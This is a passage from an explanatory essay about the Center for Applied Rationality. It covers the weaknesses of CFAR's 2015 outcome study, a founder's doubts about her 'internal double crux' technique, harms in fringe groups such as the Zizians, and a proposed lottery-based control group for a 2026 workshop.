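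The study had no control group. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but Keys explains that a larger one would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year. Instead he looked for signs that the gains had other causes. People who took the second survey after 15 months had improved no more than those who took it after six, so the gains probably didn't come from steady improvement with age. But people may sign up when they feel stuck and then recover whether or not they attend. If they recovered within six months, the results would show the same pattern. CFAR's staff told Keys that participants tended to arrive at a slightly high point in their lives, which is some reassurance, though the staff are not a neutral source. People who pay for a workshop and then answer a long survey a year later are also not typical of others who might take one.

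Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, later explained in *Comment reply* why it had achieved less than she hoped. She writes that the staff kept or dropped a technique according to how useful it seemed to them, how much students liked it and how it seemed to change the students, and that they paid too little attention to whether it helped anyone solve a problem in the outside world. Testing for this is slow and the results are often disappointing, so an instructor who skips it will produce more popular classes.

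Salamon's main example is a technique she invented called "internal double crux", in which a person holds a conversation between his gut feelings and his explicit beliefs until they agree. She wanted people to take the dangers of artificial intelligence seriously, and she featured the technique prominently in some workshops partly because it often persuaded them to. She now suspects that it often helped people talk themselves into what they already wanted to believe. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burned out doing research on AI safety. After a session with her, he was no longer worried about going back, but he burned out again about a year after he returned. Salamon had told herself that she was improving people's reasoning and not persuading them of anything, but the bias blind spot is a reason to doubt such judgments about oneself.

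Some people near the community came to much worse harm. The best-known case is a small group that journalists call the Zizians, after a blogger who had attended CFAR events and then turned against the organisation. In 2019 police arrested four people from the group who were protesting at a CFAR reunion. Prosecutors have since charged two people connected with the group with murder over killings in January 2025, including that of a US Border Patrol agent. Former members of other, non-violent groups on the edge of the community have described long sessions of psychological self-examination that left them frightened and isolated. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, interviewed people from several such groups for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025. Brennan thinks the promise of a better way of thinking attracted people who badly wanted one, and that groups became dangerous when they cut themselves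 off from anyone who might have told them they were wrong.

A few terrible cases show that a strong interest in biases doesn't prevent disastrous reasoning. Somebody who has learned to distrust ordinary opinion and accept an argument's conclusion however strange it seems has lost one of the usual warnings that the argument is wrong. But these cases can't show that studying rationality makes people dangerous, any more than a few rich Bitcoin investors can show that it makes people successful. Thousands of people have read the same essays and gone on with ordinary lives, and nobody has compared these readers with similar people who joined some other intense movement.

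In November 2025, CFAR began a pilot programme with its first main workshop since 2022, and it planned another for January 2026. In June 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, announced one more for that autumn. If more people apply than it has room for, CFAR could assign places by lottery and survey all the applicants a year later, using tasks with right answers as well as questions about how they feel. The applicants who didn't get a place would be the control group that the 2015 study lacked.
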